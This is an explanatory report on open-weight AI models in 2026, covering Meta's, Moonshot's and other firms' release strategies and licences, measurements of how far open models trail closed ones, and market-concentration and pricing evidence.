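Muse Spark was Meta's first frontier model and its first without open weights, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Muse Spark is its first frontier model*. Four months later, Meta released Glimmer, a small model distilled from Muse, under the permissive Apache 2.0 licence (Hugging Face, 2026). It also promised to release the weights of Muse Spark 1.2, then its most advanced model on the market. But when version 1.3 came out in September, Meta would not say whether it would release that model's weights, according to Constantin's *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026).

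Meta kept its promise in October by releasing Muse Spark Open, which is version 1.2 of the model (PyTorch, *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights*, 2026). It has 816 billion parameters, of which 42 billion are active, and can run on two high-end Apple desktop computers, according to Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026). Meta was already selling a better model, Muse Wonder, which it had released three days earlier as part of an effort to earn subscription income outside advertising (Faridi, *Meta Introduces Muse Wonder AI Model To Enable Advanced Agent Tasks*, 2026). Developers can buy access to Muse Wonder through an API, but the stronger Wonder Full is only for subscribers to Meta's coding product, according to Kanchwala's *Meta Launches Muse Wonder & Muse Wonder Full Advanced AI Models*.

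Zuckerberg's 2024 argument relied on Meta not selling access to its models, and it now applies only to models that Meta can afford to give away. Alexandr Wang, who leads Meta's AI work, gave a different explanation, saying that Meta generally keeps its most advanced technology closed for security and performance reasons (Kitson, 2026, *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open*). Both explanations fit the decision to keep Wonder closed, but security does not explain the commercial conditions on Muse Spark Open.

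Lambert (2026) sets out those conditions in *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed*. Products must display "Built with Muse", and users must accept Meta's list of permitted uses. Companies that deploy the model need a separate licence if their total revenue exceeds a threshold, which Lambert gives as $20 million a month. The conditions also cover the model's outputs, so it is unclear whether developers can safely train other models on those outputs. Applying conditions to outputs is in tension with Zuckerberg's August essay, which defended distillation on the principle that "you can learn from anything you can observe", according to eWeek's *Meta Reopens AI Models as Zuckerberg Warns Against 'Closed' AI*.

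Selling access can also give Meta training data. It offers developers Muse Spark 1.2 for $0.20 per million output tokens, a steep discount, if they let Meta train on their prompts and the model's answers, according to Vercel's *Muse Spark 1.2 Contributor*. People who run downloaded weights on their own machines don't send Meta this data.

### Opening the second-best model

Other companies divide their models in much the same way. In January 2025, after DeepSeek's R1 model drew worldwide attention, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company had been "on the wrong side of history" over openness. That August OpenAI released two gpt-oss models under Apache 2.0, its first open-weight language models since GPT-2. Two days later it launched GPT-5, a more capable closed model, and it has kept its flagships closed since.

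Alibaba kept its largest Qwen3 model closed in 2025. It has also not released the weights of Qwen4-Max, which it launched in November 2026, according to Bloomberg's *Alibaba Unveils New Flagship AI Model in Riposte to US Rivals* (2026). Earlier in 2026, Alibaba had been preparing to open a previous flagship, Qwen3.8 Max, under terms by which it would have asked large commercial users for a share of revenue, Exploring ChatGPT reported.

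Moonshot still releases its best models, but it has tightened the terms. Under the licence for Kimi K2, released in July 2025, companies with more than 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue only had to display the model's name. K3's licence requires large companies that sell access to sign a separate agreement, and the $20 million threshold now applies to annual rather than monthly revenue. Internal use remains free. The blog Interconnected links the change to the cost of training K3 and to Moonshot's prospects of becoming a public company. Moonshot's investors, who valued it at over $20 billion in May 2026, roughly 100 times its annual sales, will want more revenue.

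Two recent releases came from companies with other products to protect. Amazon released Ergo on December 1, 2026, and presented it as an American alternative to Chinese models, according to The Rundown AI's *Amazon's Ergo targets fast, cheap AI with open weights* (2026). Amazon also rents out computing and sells access to Anthropic's stronger closed models, so it can profit whichever model a customer chooses.

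The French company Mistral has changed its policy repeatedly. It kept its first Large model closed in February 2024, released the second that July for research use only, and released the third under the Apache 2.0 license in December 2025. It announced Large 4 with test scores in mid-October 2026 and released the weights later that month. Outsiders can run and alter Ergo and Large 4, as they can Inkling, but cannot rebuild any of the three from the weights.

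### Dependence on a few sponsors

If open weights are supposed to counter the power of a few companies, it matters how many companies supply them. About ten companies in China, the United States and France have recently released strong models, which is more than the number of labs at the closed frontier. But anyone who wants the strongest open weights has to rely on a few Chinese companies. Lambert ranked Muse Spark Open behind Kimi K3 and Zhipu's GLM-5.3. He wrote that without Muse Spark Open and Beam, a model from the American start-up Reflection, more than 20 Chinese open-weight models would have been better than the best Western one.

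These companies are not fully independent of one another either. Moonshot's investors include Alibaba and Tencent, which develop their own models, and Inkling's training relied partly on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. A decision in Beijing to restrict releases, or investors' demands for profit, could affect most of the leading suppliers at once. Moonshot introduced its new revenue clause in July 2026, Alibaba was soon preparing a similar one, and Meta's licence followed in October.

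One reply is that sponsors compete, so when one stops releasing weights, another has a chance to win its users. Some evidence supports this. After Meta closed Muse Spark in April, developers could still download strong Chinese models, and Zuckerberg gave competition from those models as one reason for returning to open release. Foster (2025), in *Openness in AI and downstream governance*, expects such rivalry to keep openness important to the industry and perhaps to expand it. He calls the practice "strategic market openness" because firms open their models to improve their market position. But companies can also copy one another's stricter terms, as they did with revenue clauses, and they can compete for users without opening their best models.

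Another reply is that nobody can take back weights that people have already downloaded. Meta could not recall Llama when it closed Muse Spark, and Moonshot's tighter terms for K3 did not change the licence for K2. A business that has built a product on K2 can keep running the model even if Moonshot closes its next one or goes bankrupt, a protection that customers of a closed model don't have.

Old weights lose value, but how fast depends on the job. If Kimi K2.6 can handle DoorDash's simpler tasks now, it will probably still handle them in two years. An old model is a bigger problem for a software company whose competitors use the latest closed models, because its product gets worse by comparison. Users can extend a model's life with further training, as Cursor did with Kimi, but few could afford to pre-train a successor.

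Downloaded weights therefore protect users better against losing access altogether than against falling behind. To keep up, users depend on companies to publish new models, and those companies need a reason to publish each one. Public and non-profit projects such as Apertus and Olmo do not need a commercial reason, but with their current computing they could not replace Kimi K3 if Moonshot stopped releasing weights.

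## How far open-weight models trail closed ones

The best open-weight models can do roughly what the best closed models could do a few months earlier. Estimates for 2026 range from two to ten months, depending on which tests researchers use and when they measure the gap.

### Measuring the lag

Let S be the best score that any open-weight model has reached by date t, and let T(S) be the first date on which a publicly available closed model scored at least S. The lag is

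L(t) = t − T(S)

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the lag using the Progress Index, a scale from the independent tester Artificial Analysis for comparing models from different years. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 337, a level Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached on September 1, 2026. When Moonshot published K3.1 Pro's weights on November 4, the lag was 64 days. By December 3 it was 93 days, although neither model had changed, because the lag is counted from September 1 to the date of measurement.

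The lag grows by a day every day, because t moves forward while T(S) stays fixed, and drops when someone releases a better open-weight model. Kimi K3, the previous version, was 95 days behind when its weights came out in late July. If no other open-weight model had passed K3 in the 100 days before K3.1 Pro came out, the lag would have climbed to 195 days before falling to 64, and would have averaged 145 days over that period. The lag on release days is therefore much shorter than the average lag.

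A new closed model widens the gap in points but doesn't change the lag. On December 3 the closed leader, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368, which is 31 points more than K3.1 Pro. Nobody can know how long open-weight models will take to reach 368 until one does.

American open-weight models are further behind than Chinese ones. Amazon's Ergo scored 323 and was 175 days behind at its release on December 1. Raschka puts Meta's Llama 3.1 405B 71 days behind at its release in 2024, and DeepSeek's R1 130 days behind in January 2025.

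### Why the estimates differ

Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a single Capabilities Index and averages the lag over every day in a period. From January 1 to May 28, 2026, open-weight models trailed closed ones by an average of four months, or 8 points on the index, about the difference between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Epoch's earlier estimate, for January 2023 to October 2025, was three months.

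The measured lag depends partly on what counts as catching up. Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6 on the index, but its margin of error runs from 148.4 to 159.3, which includes GPT-5.5's score of 158.2. To allow for this uncertainty, Epoch AI recalculates the index many times from random resamples of the test results. It treats an open-weight model as level with a closed one if the open-weight model scores higher in at least 5% of the recalculations. Under this generous rule, the average lag is four months. It rises to six months if the open-weight model's central estimate has to be higher than the closed model's.

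Another approach compares the length of the tasks that models can complete. The research group METR estimates how long a task can be, in hours of a skilled person's time, before a model fails at it half the time. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) fits trends to METR's data and arrives at a lag of 4.4 months. The closed models' task length doubles every 5.5 months in this fit, so the best closed model can handle tasks

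2^(4.4 ÷ 5.5) ≈ 1.74

times as long as the best open-weight model can. If the closed model manages 12-hour tasks, the open-weight model manages tasks of about 7 hours. Mozilla, which campaigns for open AI, also finds that the open-weight models' task length doubles faster, every 3.9 months. Extending both trends would put open-weight models ahead in about 11 months.

Such projections have a poor record. In June 2026, Dborin (2026), in *Prediction*, extended the trend in the lag on Artificial Analysis's headline index and found that it would reach zero on December 3, 2026. Dborin, who founded the AI company Doubleword, did not trust the result and repeated the analysis on 18 of Artificial Analysis's measures. The average lag had stayed just under five months. The lag in coding had fallen from 15 months to one or two, while most of the others had grown moderately. On December 3, Raschka found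 a lag of three months, though on a different index.

In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues at the research firm SemiAnalysis (2026) argue against drawing a single trend line through the whole history. Every benchmark eventually becomes too easy, so they divide the period into three eras (early scaling, reasoning and agents) and test each era's models on benchmarks from that time. At the start of an era, a closed lab jumps ahead with an advance, and its competitors then work out how to copy it. The time open-weight models take to match an era's first closed model has halved with each new era.

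This is compatible with a lag that stays near five months. By the time open-weight models match the first closed model of an era, the closed labs have released something better.

### Where closed models lead most

Open-weight models do best in coding. Moonshot's Kimi K3, unveiled in July 2026, beat Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in a ranking of front-end coding, the work of building websites and interfaces. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reports that until then, American officials and AI companies had taken comfort in estimates of a six- to twelve-month lead. On Terminal-Bench, which tests work at a computer's command line, K3 scored 88.3 and Sol 88.8, according to Mozilla, though developers ran most of these tests themselves.

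Closed models have a larger lead in professional knowledge work. Mozilla reports that Fable 5 is 92 Elo points ahead of K3 on a test of such work, which on the usual Elo scale means graders would prefer Fable's work about 63% of the time. The gap is also large for very long documents. When testers hid several facts in a million tokens of text, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro retrieved 89% of them and DeepSeek V4 Pro retrieved 41%. Open-weight models trail by about seven months on a test that uses photos of half-built IKEA furniture, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*.

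In cybersecurity, open-weight models trail closed ones by six to seven months. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* bases this estimate on Zhipu's GLM-5.3, the strongest open-weight model on Epoch AI's index of cyber ability as of October 2026. The index combines about fifteen benchmarks, which mostly test whether a model can write an exploit, a program that takes advantage of a security flaw.

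Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), both government bodies, tested Kimi K3's hacking skills in July 2026 and published the results in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). One test, ExploitBench, gives a model 41 known flaws in the software that runs web pages in Google's Chrome browser. K3 never ran code of its choice on the target, the most serious kind of attack, whereas the strongest models did so for 20 flaws on average. In a simulated attack on a company network, K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average, and the strongest American models reached step 28.5. But K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts.

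Long tasks magnify small differences in reliability. Suppose one model gets each of 32 steps right 99% of the time and another gets each right 97% of the time. If a single mistake ends the attempt, the first model finishes 72% of attempts and the second only 38%. This may partly explain why open-weight models can nearly match closed ones on short questions but fall well behind as agents.

### Tests that developers cannot see

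If a benchmark's questions are public, developers can train models on them, by accident or on purpose, or on very similar ones. Developers of closed models can do this too, but Epoch AI warns that open-weight models tend to do worse than closed ones on private tests, so its estimate of an average four-month lag may be too low.

*How far behind are open models*, by the WeirdML benchmark team, compares open-weight and closed models on nine public benchmarks and eight private ones. It sets a series of score thresholds for each benchmark, mostly 5 percentage points apart, and measures how long after the first closed model the first open-weight model crossed each one. For example, OpenAI's o1-preview came out on September 12, 2024, and DeepSeek's R1 crossed several of the same thresholds on January 20, 2025, a lag of 4.3 months. In spring 2026 the lag was four to six months on public benchmarks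 and eight to ten on private ones. On both, it had been shortest around R1's release and had grown since.

These figures from private benchmarks may overstate the gap. OpenAI had access to one of the benchmarks, FrontierMath, and that access could have raised closed models' scores. Testers also tend to run open-weight models through outside hosting companies that promise not to keep the questions, and a badly configured host can lower a model's score.

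CAISI (2026) avoided the hosting problem by running DeepSeek V4 Pro on its own cloud servers. DeepSeek's chosen benchmarks suggest that V4 Pro was about as good as closed models released two months earlier. On CAISI's tests, which included two sets of non-public tasks, it performed more like GPT-5, which was eight months old. CAISI uses a method from educational testing that estimates a model's ability, θ, and each task's difficulty, δ, from the pattern of successes and failures. The probability that the model solves the task is

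p = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−(θ − δ)))

When a model's ability θ equals a task's difficulty δ, the model has an even chance of solving the task. Because the method accounts for difficulty, it can compare models that did not all take the same tests. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* cautions that CAISI probably has a political agenda, since it is part of the US government. But CAISI did commit to its set of tests before seeing the results, and reproduced DeepSeek's own score on one benchmark to check its setup.

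The measured lag for a single model can vary more than threefold depending on the test. Zhipu released GLM-5.2 on June 16, 2026, and claimed that its coding ability was between that of Anthropic's Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. The table compares this claim with three other assessments: yaroslavvb's *How far behind is open-source AI?* (2026), UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* and CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026).

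| Source | What it measured | Comparable closed model | Approximate lag at release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhipu | Coding | Between Opus 4.7 (April 2026) and Opus 4.8 | 2 months or less |
| yaroslavvb | Artificial Analysis's headline index | GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | 3.4 months |
| UK AISI | Short cybersecurity tasks | Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 4 months |
| CAISI | Overall ability | GPT-5.2 (December 2025) | 6 months |
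| UK AISI | Simulated attacks on networks | Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 7 months |

These differences depend on how hard the tests are as well as on whether their questions are secret. On PortBench, a private test in which models rewrite a program in another programming language, GLM-5.2 scored 42% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%, according to CAISI. Both models scored above 95% on three public sets of competition mathematics, but these are now too easy to separate strong models, so the similar scores are weak evidence of training to the test. Hard tasks with many steps reveal a gap even when the questions are public. On the public test ExploitBench, GLM-5.2 scored 21% and GPT-5.5 scored 41%.

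Six to eight months was probably a better estimate than three or four of how far open-weight models trailed closed ones on unfamiliar, demanding work in mid-2026. The broad comparisons on private tests predate Kimi K3, which may have shortened the lag.

### Models the labs have not released

All these measurements count from the date a closed model becomes available, so they leave out the time between a lab finishing a model and releasing it. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI announced its o3 model on December 20, 2024, and released it on April 16, 2025. For nearly four months, a comparison of released models would have missed a model OpenAI already had.

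If open-weight models trail released closed models by L months, and closed labs hold their models back for h months before release, then open-weight models trail the labs' internal models by L + h months. Open-weight developers also have finished models that they haven't released, so a fair comparison between developers would add to L only the difference between the two delays. But the full delay h matters to people who depend on released weights.

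Labs may also restrict access to a model instead of delaying it. In April 2026, Anthropic offered Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organisations. In CAISI's tests, it scored 57% on ExploitBench, well above GPT-5.5 and nearly three times GLM-5.2's score. Outsiders knew that this model existed, but they can't measure how far open-weight models trail those that labs use internally and have not announced.

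### How followers catch up

Developers who are behind can use methods that others have published. Kimi K3 processes long texts with Kimi Delta Attention. Nathan Lambert explains in Interconnects' *Kimi K3* that the technique is closely related to Gated DeltaNet, a method from late 2024 that built on academic work and also influenced models from Alibaba and Ai2. Moonshot in turn published a technical report on K3 and some of the software it uses to run the model, according to The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure* (2026).

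The compute needed to train a model to a given level also falls over time. Moonshot claims that K3's design and training methods are about 2.5 times as efficient as K2's, which would mean they need 40% of the compute to reach the same result. Epoch AI's figures suggest a larger reduction over a short period. xAI's Grok 4 scored 147.4 on the Capabilities Index in July 2025 after using an estimated 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Kimi K2.5 scored 148.2 six and a half months later with about 5.8 × 10²⁴, roughly one eighty-sixth as much. The compute estimate for Grok is speculative, and the one for Kimi excludes whatever other developers used to produce the methods and data that Moonshot reused. Even if the true gap is ten times smaller, a developer that reaches the same level a few months later can use far less compute.

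Followers also avoid some failed experiments because the leader has already shown that a result is possible. Interconnects suggests that Chinese labs are efficient partly because they concentrate on catching up, while American labs spend more on finding the next big advance. Until recently, Chinese labs also had fewer customers to serve, so they could use a larger share of their chips for training.

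Distillation, or training on a stronger model's answers, can shorten the process further. It replaces some of the expert work of writing examples, but the developer needs access to the stronger model. A lab can therefore slow distillation by blocking suspicious accounts, or prevent it by giving outsiders no access to the model.

### The dispute over Kimi K3

In July 2026, Michael Kratsios, the director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's Fable to build Kimi K3. He also said that Moonshot had acquired servers with Nvidia's GB300 chips and had used GB300s in Thailand, "likely to train its AI models". The United States bars the sale of these chips to Chinese companies. *White House* (Stan, 2026) reports that Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, disagreed and said that the answer was to embrace Chinese AI, not to ban it.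 Nvidia had an interest in that position because export controls limit what it can sell. Huang's argument was about policy, and it doesn't settle whether Moonshot did what Kratsios alleged.

The dates make it unlikely that Fable accounts for most of K3's ability. Anthropic released Fable 5 in June, and Moonshot unveiled K3 on July 16. A few weeks is enough to collect Fable's answers and use them in post-training, but not to pre-train a model with 2.8 trillion parameters. Moonshot could have distilled earlier Claude models over a longer period, though that would be a different accusation.

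Lambert argues in Interconnects that distillation from closed American models contributed at most a small part of K3's ability. He had visited Moonshot and admired its researchers, so he is not a detached observer, but he also gives technical reasons, such as K3's new architecture. On the chips, he is closer to Kratsios, writing that he increasingly hears of Chinese labs evading export controls to get substantial training compute.

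The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may explain K3's weakness in cybersecurity. This is plausible, because the public versions of American models have safeguards that block many requests to write exploits, so a model trained on their answers would have had few good examples to learn from. But K3 would have the same weakness if Moonshot had put less effort into cybersecurity.

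If distillation played a large part, closed labs could lengthen the lag by guarding their models' answers more carefully. If published methods and skilled researchers matter more, as seems likely for K3, this would have less effect.

### Will open-weight models always be catching up?

Lambert does not expect open-weight models ever to catch up with closed ones, according to Turing Post. He thinks their main value is that they let many people do research that companies would not, so he considers catching up the wrong way to judge them.

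The record so far supports his prediction. On the broad measures above, the lag has averaged three to six months since 2023, and longer on private tests. Companies' incentives also favour a continued lag. A developer that overtook OpenAI and Anthropic could charge high prices for access, which would give it a strong reason to keep its best model closed, as Meta and Alibaba have done with theirs. The lag therefore reflects what companies choose to release as well as their technical ability.

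An open-weight model could still take the public lead, at least for a while, if Anthropic and OpenAI stumbled or withheld their new models for longer. Moonshot released the weights of Kimi K3 even though the model led in front-end coding at the time. Lambert estimated that K3 had cut the lag to between three and five months, from six to nine. He ranked it third among the labs' best models, behind Anthropic's and OpenAI's but ahead of those from Google, Meta and SpaceXAI.

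A constant lag does not mean a constant difference in ability. If the best closed models gain r points a month, a lag of L months corresponds to a gap of about

G = r × L

points. Epoch AI's averages of 8 points and four months imply 2 points a month. If progress doubled in speed and the lag stayed at four months, the gap would grow to 16 points. For task lengths, the effect is larger. With a lag of 4.4 months and a doubling time of 5.5 months, closed models handle tasks 1.74 times as long. If the doubling time fell to 2.75 months, the ratio would be about 3, and at 1.1 months it would be 16.

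If progress speeds up while the gap in points stays the same, the lag in months gets shorter, even though open-weight models are no closer to closed ones in ability.

If AI progress sped up, free models that can do a given job would arrive sooner, but a four-month lag would be a much greater disadvantage for companies whose competitors use the best closed models. If the leading labs also used unreleased models to speed up their own research, open-weight developers would struggle to keep the lag from growing.

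## Whether open weights reduce concentration in the AI market

Open-weight models are cheap and trail the leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google by only a few months. On some platforms they now handle most of the traffic, but they bring in a much smaller share of the revenue. They have made it cheaper to run a capable model, largely because dozens of companies compete to host the same weights. Those companies still need chips and data centres, most of which belong to a few firms.

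### Measuring concentration

Economists usually measure market concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index (HHI), which squares each firm's share of the market and adds up the results:

HHI = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²

The index runs from near 0, for a market of many small firms, to 1, for a monopoly. Squaring each firm's market share gives large firms more weight. One firm with half the market adds 0.25, while five firms with a tenth each add 0.05 together.

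The result depends on who gets credit for each sale or download. People often download an open model from a repackager, who has compressed it or converted it to run on a laptop. Suppose ten repackagers each have 10% of downloads. The index is 10 × 0.1² = 0.10, which is low. Now suppose six of them repackage one developer's model, and the other four repackage models from four different developers. If the credit goes to the developers, the index is

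0.6² + 4 × 0.1² = 0.40

although nobody has downloaded anything different. The lower figure describes how many groups distribute models, and the higher one describes how many developers those groups depend on.

### Who makes the models that people download

*Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) applied this index to Hugging Face, the main website for sharing open models. Some of the researchers work at Hugging Face. They used the site's complete download history from June 2020 to August 2025, which covers 851,000 models and 2.2 billion downloads.

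Raw download counts are misleading because programs do much of the downloading. The team counted at most one download of a model per user per day and dropped models with fewer than 200 downloads in total. That removed more than half of the models on the site but only 2.4% of the downloads. Automated downloads still inflated the counts for some old models. For example, vLLM, a popular program for running language models, fetches a small, outdated Meta model whenever its developers test a change. To measure popularity, the team therefore counted a download only if the model was less than a year old. Annotators also examined 2,875 of the most popular models by hand to record details such as whether the training data was available.

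Before late 2022, Google, Meta and OpenAI together accounted for 40–60% of downloads. After Stable Diffusion came out, thousands of hobbyists began to publish their own versions of it. When downloads of modified models are credited to the original developers, the share of downloads going to developers outside the top 20 rose from 20% to more than 50%. Companies' share of downloads fell from 69% in the years up to 2022 to 37% in 2025, while the share of unaffiliated individuals rose from 17% to 39%.

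Concentration rose again in 2025, whether measured by model, developer or country. Among models created in the year to August 2025, those from DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen team had 14% of downloads. China's share was 17.1%, passing the United States' share for the first time.

Even so, downloads across all kinds of open AI, including image and speech models, were widely spread. The ten largest uploaders had 53% of that year's downloads, and the largest, a group that repackages models for the desktop program LM Studio, had 16.4%. These shares give a concentration index of about 0.05. Counting all of the LM Studio group's uploads as Qwen's, which is an extreme assumption, would raise the index only to about 0.07.

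Models also became less open over the same period. Those with available training data accounted for 79.3% of downloads in 2022 and about 39% in 2025, when downloads of merely open-weight models overtook them for the first time. Users had more developers to choose from but were less likely to get a model that anyone could check against its training data or rebuild.

Downloads of language models are far more concentrated. In *The ATOM Report*, Lambert and Brand (2026) counted 2.04 billion downloads of about 1,500 models up to March 2026. Qwen had 942 million of these and Meta's Llama had 476 million, and these two shares alone put the index above 0.26. Downloads in recent months are even more concentrated. In February 2026, Qwen models had 153.6 million downloads, more than twice as many as the next eight large developers combined. Among those nine developers alone, the index was at least 0.47.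 That month, 69% of new fine-tuned and adapted models were based on Qwen, up from 1% in January 2024.

Qwen's lead comes mostly from small models. Models with fewer than 10 billion parameters account for about three-quarters of the downloads that Lambert and Brand tracked, partly because they are cheap to run and convenient for automated tests. Six small Qwen models had as many downloads in February as all the models from OpenAI, Nvidia, Moonshot, Mistral, Zhipu and MiniMax combined. Among models with more than 250 billion parameters, DeepSeek leads, with 47% of downloads.

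To adjust for model size, Lambert and Brand divide a model's downloads by those of the tenth most popular model in its size class the same number of days after release. On this measure, the larger of OpenAI's two gpt-oss models scored 20 after 180 days, while DeepSeek V3.2 never reached 1. American models can therefore still attract many users when they are good for their size, although few compete with Qwen among small models.

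Downloads are a poor guide to how much people use a model. A hosting company may download a file once and serve a million customers from its own copy, while a faulty test script may download the same file every hour. Some users get their models elsewhere, such as the Chinese site ModelScope. Closed models have no downloads, so download counts cannot show whether open models are taking business from closed ones.

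### Traffic and revenue

OpenRouter, a service that passes software developers' requests to hundreds of open and closed models, gives a better comparison. In *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy*, Nagle and Yue (2025) analysed its traffic from May to September 2025 and found that open models processed 21% of the tokens and earned 4% of the revenue. In one week of September, Anthropic's models earned $2.7 million through the service, while DeepSeek's earned $76,000, the most for any developer of open models.

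The gap between the two shares comes from price. An average token from an open model cost about 16% as much as one from a closed model, although open models scored about 90% as high on GPQA, the graduate-level science test. If T is the open models' share of tokens and p is their price relative to closed models, their share of revenue is

R = pT ÷ (pT + 1 − T)

With T = 0.207 and p = 0.157, this gives 3.9%, close to the measured figure.

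Open-weight models' share of traffic has risen a great deal since then. Tunguz's *The Thriving Ecosystem of Open Models* (2026) put their share of OpenRouter's tokens at 69% in late August 2026, counting only models that OpenRouter names. Constellation Research's *Open-Weight Models Are Gaining Ground in Enterprise AI* reports a similar rise on a gateway run by Vercel, a website and app hosting company.

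| Service | Period | Open-weight share of tokens |
|---|---|---|
| OpenRouter | May to September 2025 | 21% |
| OpenRouter | Late August 2026 | 69% |
| Vercel | June 24, 2026 | 28% |
| Vercel | August 22, 2026 | 62% |

If relative prices had stayed as they were in 2025, open models with a 69% share of tokens would earn about 26% of the revenue. That would be six times their share a year earlier, but closed models would still earn nearly three quarters. *State of AI* (2026), a study of 100 trillion tokens of OpenRouter traffic, suggests that open models' share of revenue is smaller than their share of tokens because customers tend to use closed models for valuable tasks and open models for cheap, high-volume work.

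Open models' shares of the whole market are probably lower. OpenRouter handled only about 1% of world spending on running models in 2025, and Nagle told MIT Sloan that its users are more willing than most to use open models. Someone who wants only Claude can buy it directly from Anthropic. Longpre and colleagues decided against using OpenRouter's figures, partly because the figures overrepresent models that are hard to buy elsewhere. The figures also leave out subscriptions to chatbots such as ChatGPT, which are a large part of the AI business.

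Chinese developers have gained the most from the growth in open-weight traffic. According to Lambert and Brand, the Chinese share of OpenRouter tokens among the ten most-used open models each month rose from 2.8% to more than 70% in 14 months. Mozilla reports that eight of the ten most-used models on OpenRouter in August 2026 had open weights, and that Chinese companies had built seven of those eight.

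However, no Chinese company has a secure lead. DeepSeek's share of open-model tokens fell from 76% in June 2025 to 31% in January 2026. Xiaomi took 27% within about a month of releasing its model. Meta's share had fallen from 37% to nothing in the seven months to August 2025. Because the leader changes this often, customers have more bargaining power than would be expected from the market's HHI, although all the recent leaders are subject to the Chinese government.

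Du (2026) estimates in *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* that the concentration index for the whole market in access to language models, open and closed, fell from 0.456 in early 2023 to 0.209 in early 2026. Du calls the 2026 figure "moderately concentrated", using an old cut-off of 0.25 for highly concentrated markets. The US merger guidelines adopted in 2023 set the cut-off at 0.18, so the market still counts as highly concentrated under them.

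Open weights probably explain only part of this fall. OpenAI's share dropped from 65% to 34%, which alone lowered the index by 0.31, more than the total decline. Some of that lost share went to closed rivals such as Anthropic and Google. DeepSeek had 13% by the end. If OpenAI had kept that 13%, the index would be about 0.30, so DeepSeek accounts for at most about a third of the decline. These figures are rough, because market shares in AI are hard to establish.

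### Why customers pay more than they seem to need to

In 2025, many customers paid for a closed model when a cheaper open one scored higher. Nagle and Yue give the example of OpenAI's GPT-4.1, which cost $2.00 per million tokens and scored 67% on GPQA. One of Alibaba's Qwen models cost $0.18 and scored 75%, yet GPT-4.1 had far more users.

To estimate what such choices cost, Nagle and Yue took each closed model in each week of summer 2025 and looked for an open model that was both cheaper and better on a benchmark. Where they found one, they calculated the bill if every user had switched. Total spending fell by between 57% and 80%, depending on the benchmark and on how they chose the replacement, with a median of 70.6%. They then applied the median to an estimate that businesses would spend $35.1 billion on model access in 2025:

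0.706 × $35.1 billion ≈ $24.8 billion

Other estimates of the market's size, together with the highest rate of savings, give as much as $48.3 billion.

These figures are an uncertain guide to what customers could easily have saved. They are extrapolated from less than 1% of the market and based on the assumption that only price and test scores matter. A bank may have good reasons to avoid a Chinese model, or to prefer a supplier that guarantees reliable service by contract. A model that writes longer answers uses more tokens, which can cancel out a lower price per token. Nagle and Yue point out that some customers could have saved money by switching to a cheaper closed model instead.

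They also estimated that existing users of open models would have paid between $350 million and $1.23 billion more for the year if those models had not existed. This is a better measure of what people actually saved by using open models, and it is at most a twentieth of the headline figure.

Mozilla's developer survey helps explain why companies do not switch to open models. Of the developers surveyed, 79% use open models, 71% use closed ones, and half use both. But open models reach production, meaning a product or service people rely on, 12 percentage points less often than closed ones. Large companies get closed models into production more reliably than small companies do, but they have no such advantage with open models.

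The developers' most common complaints about open models were:

- the cost of computing (27%)
- security, privacy or legal compliance (26%)
- maintenance and updates (24%)
- the difficulty of deploying and scaling the model (23%)
- a lack of specialised support (22%)

Only 17% complained that the models were not good enough. Developers who had given up on open models complained more about operational problems than those who still used them, while both groups complained about cost and compliance equally often. Mozilla concludes that better tools would help more than better models. That is plausible, but better tools would not remove the cost of computing. A company can avoid most of the work of running an open model by renting it from a host, but it would then need to trust the host as it would trust OpenAI. Many closed services also have the security certifications that business customers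 require.

### How open weights can cap prices without winning customers

A free model can help people who never use it, because they can threaten to switch. Say a customer values the closed model's answers at v_c and the open model's at v_o, per million tokens. The open model costs p_o, and switching would cost s, spread over the same number of tokens. The customer will stay with the closed model as long as its price, p_c, satisfies

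p_c ≤ p_o + (v_c − v_o) + s

Nagle and Yue found average prices of $0.23 for open models and $1.86 for closed ones. If a closed model's answers are worth $1.20 more to a customer and switching would cost $0.60, the closed company can charge up to $2.03 and still keep the customer, so $1.86 is low enough. If a new open model cuts that advantage to $0.60, the limit drops to $1.43. The closed company then has to lower its price to keep the customer, even though the open model has gained no market share.

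Customers differ in what they will pay. *How should AI be priced?*, a paper from the Toulouse School of Economics, models a market in which customers with low-value tasks move to the open alternative and those with high-value tasks stay with the closed company. The company's best response is to cut prices for the customers in between. The predicted split matches the division of work between open and closed models on OpenRouter fairly well.

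There is some evidence that open weights have lowered closed models' prices. *Token Economics for LLM Agents* (2026) cites industry reports that DeepSeek has set the benchmark for Chinese model prices since early 2025, even for customers who never switched to it. Du found that the worldwide trend in prices changed most sharply in May 2024. That month DeepSeek launched its V2 model at $0.14 per million input tokens. OpenAI followed in July with GPT-4o-mini at $0.15.

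But OpenAI had also launched GPT-4o in May, at $5 compared with $30 for GPT-4, so the timing does not separate the effect of open weights from the effects of competition among closed labs and cheaper technology. Du's test also overstates statistical certainty because it tries many dates and keeps the one with the strongest result.

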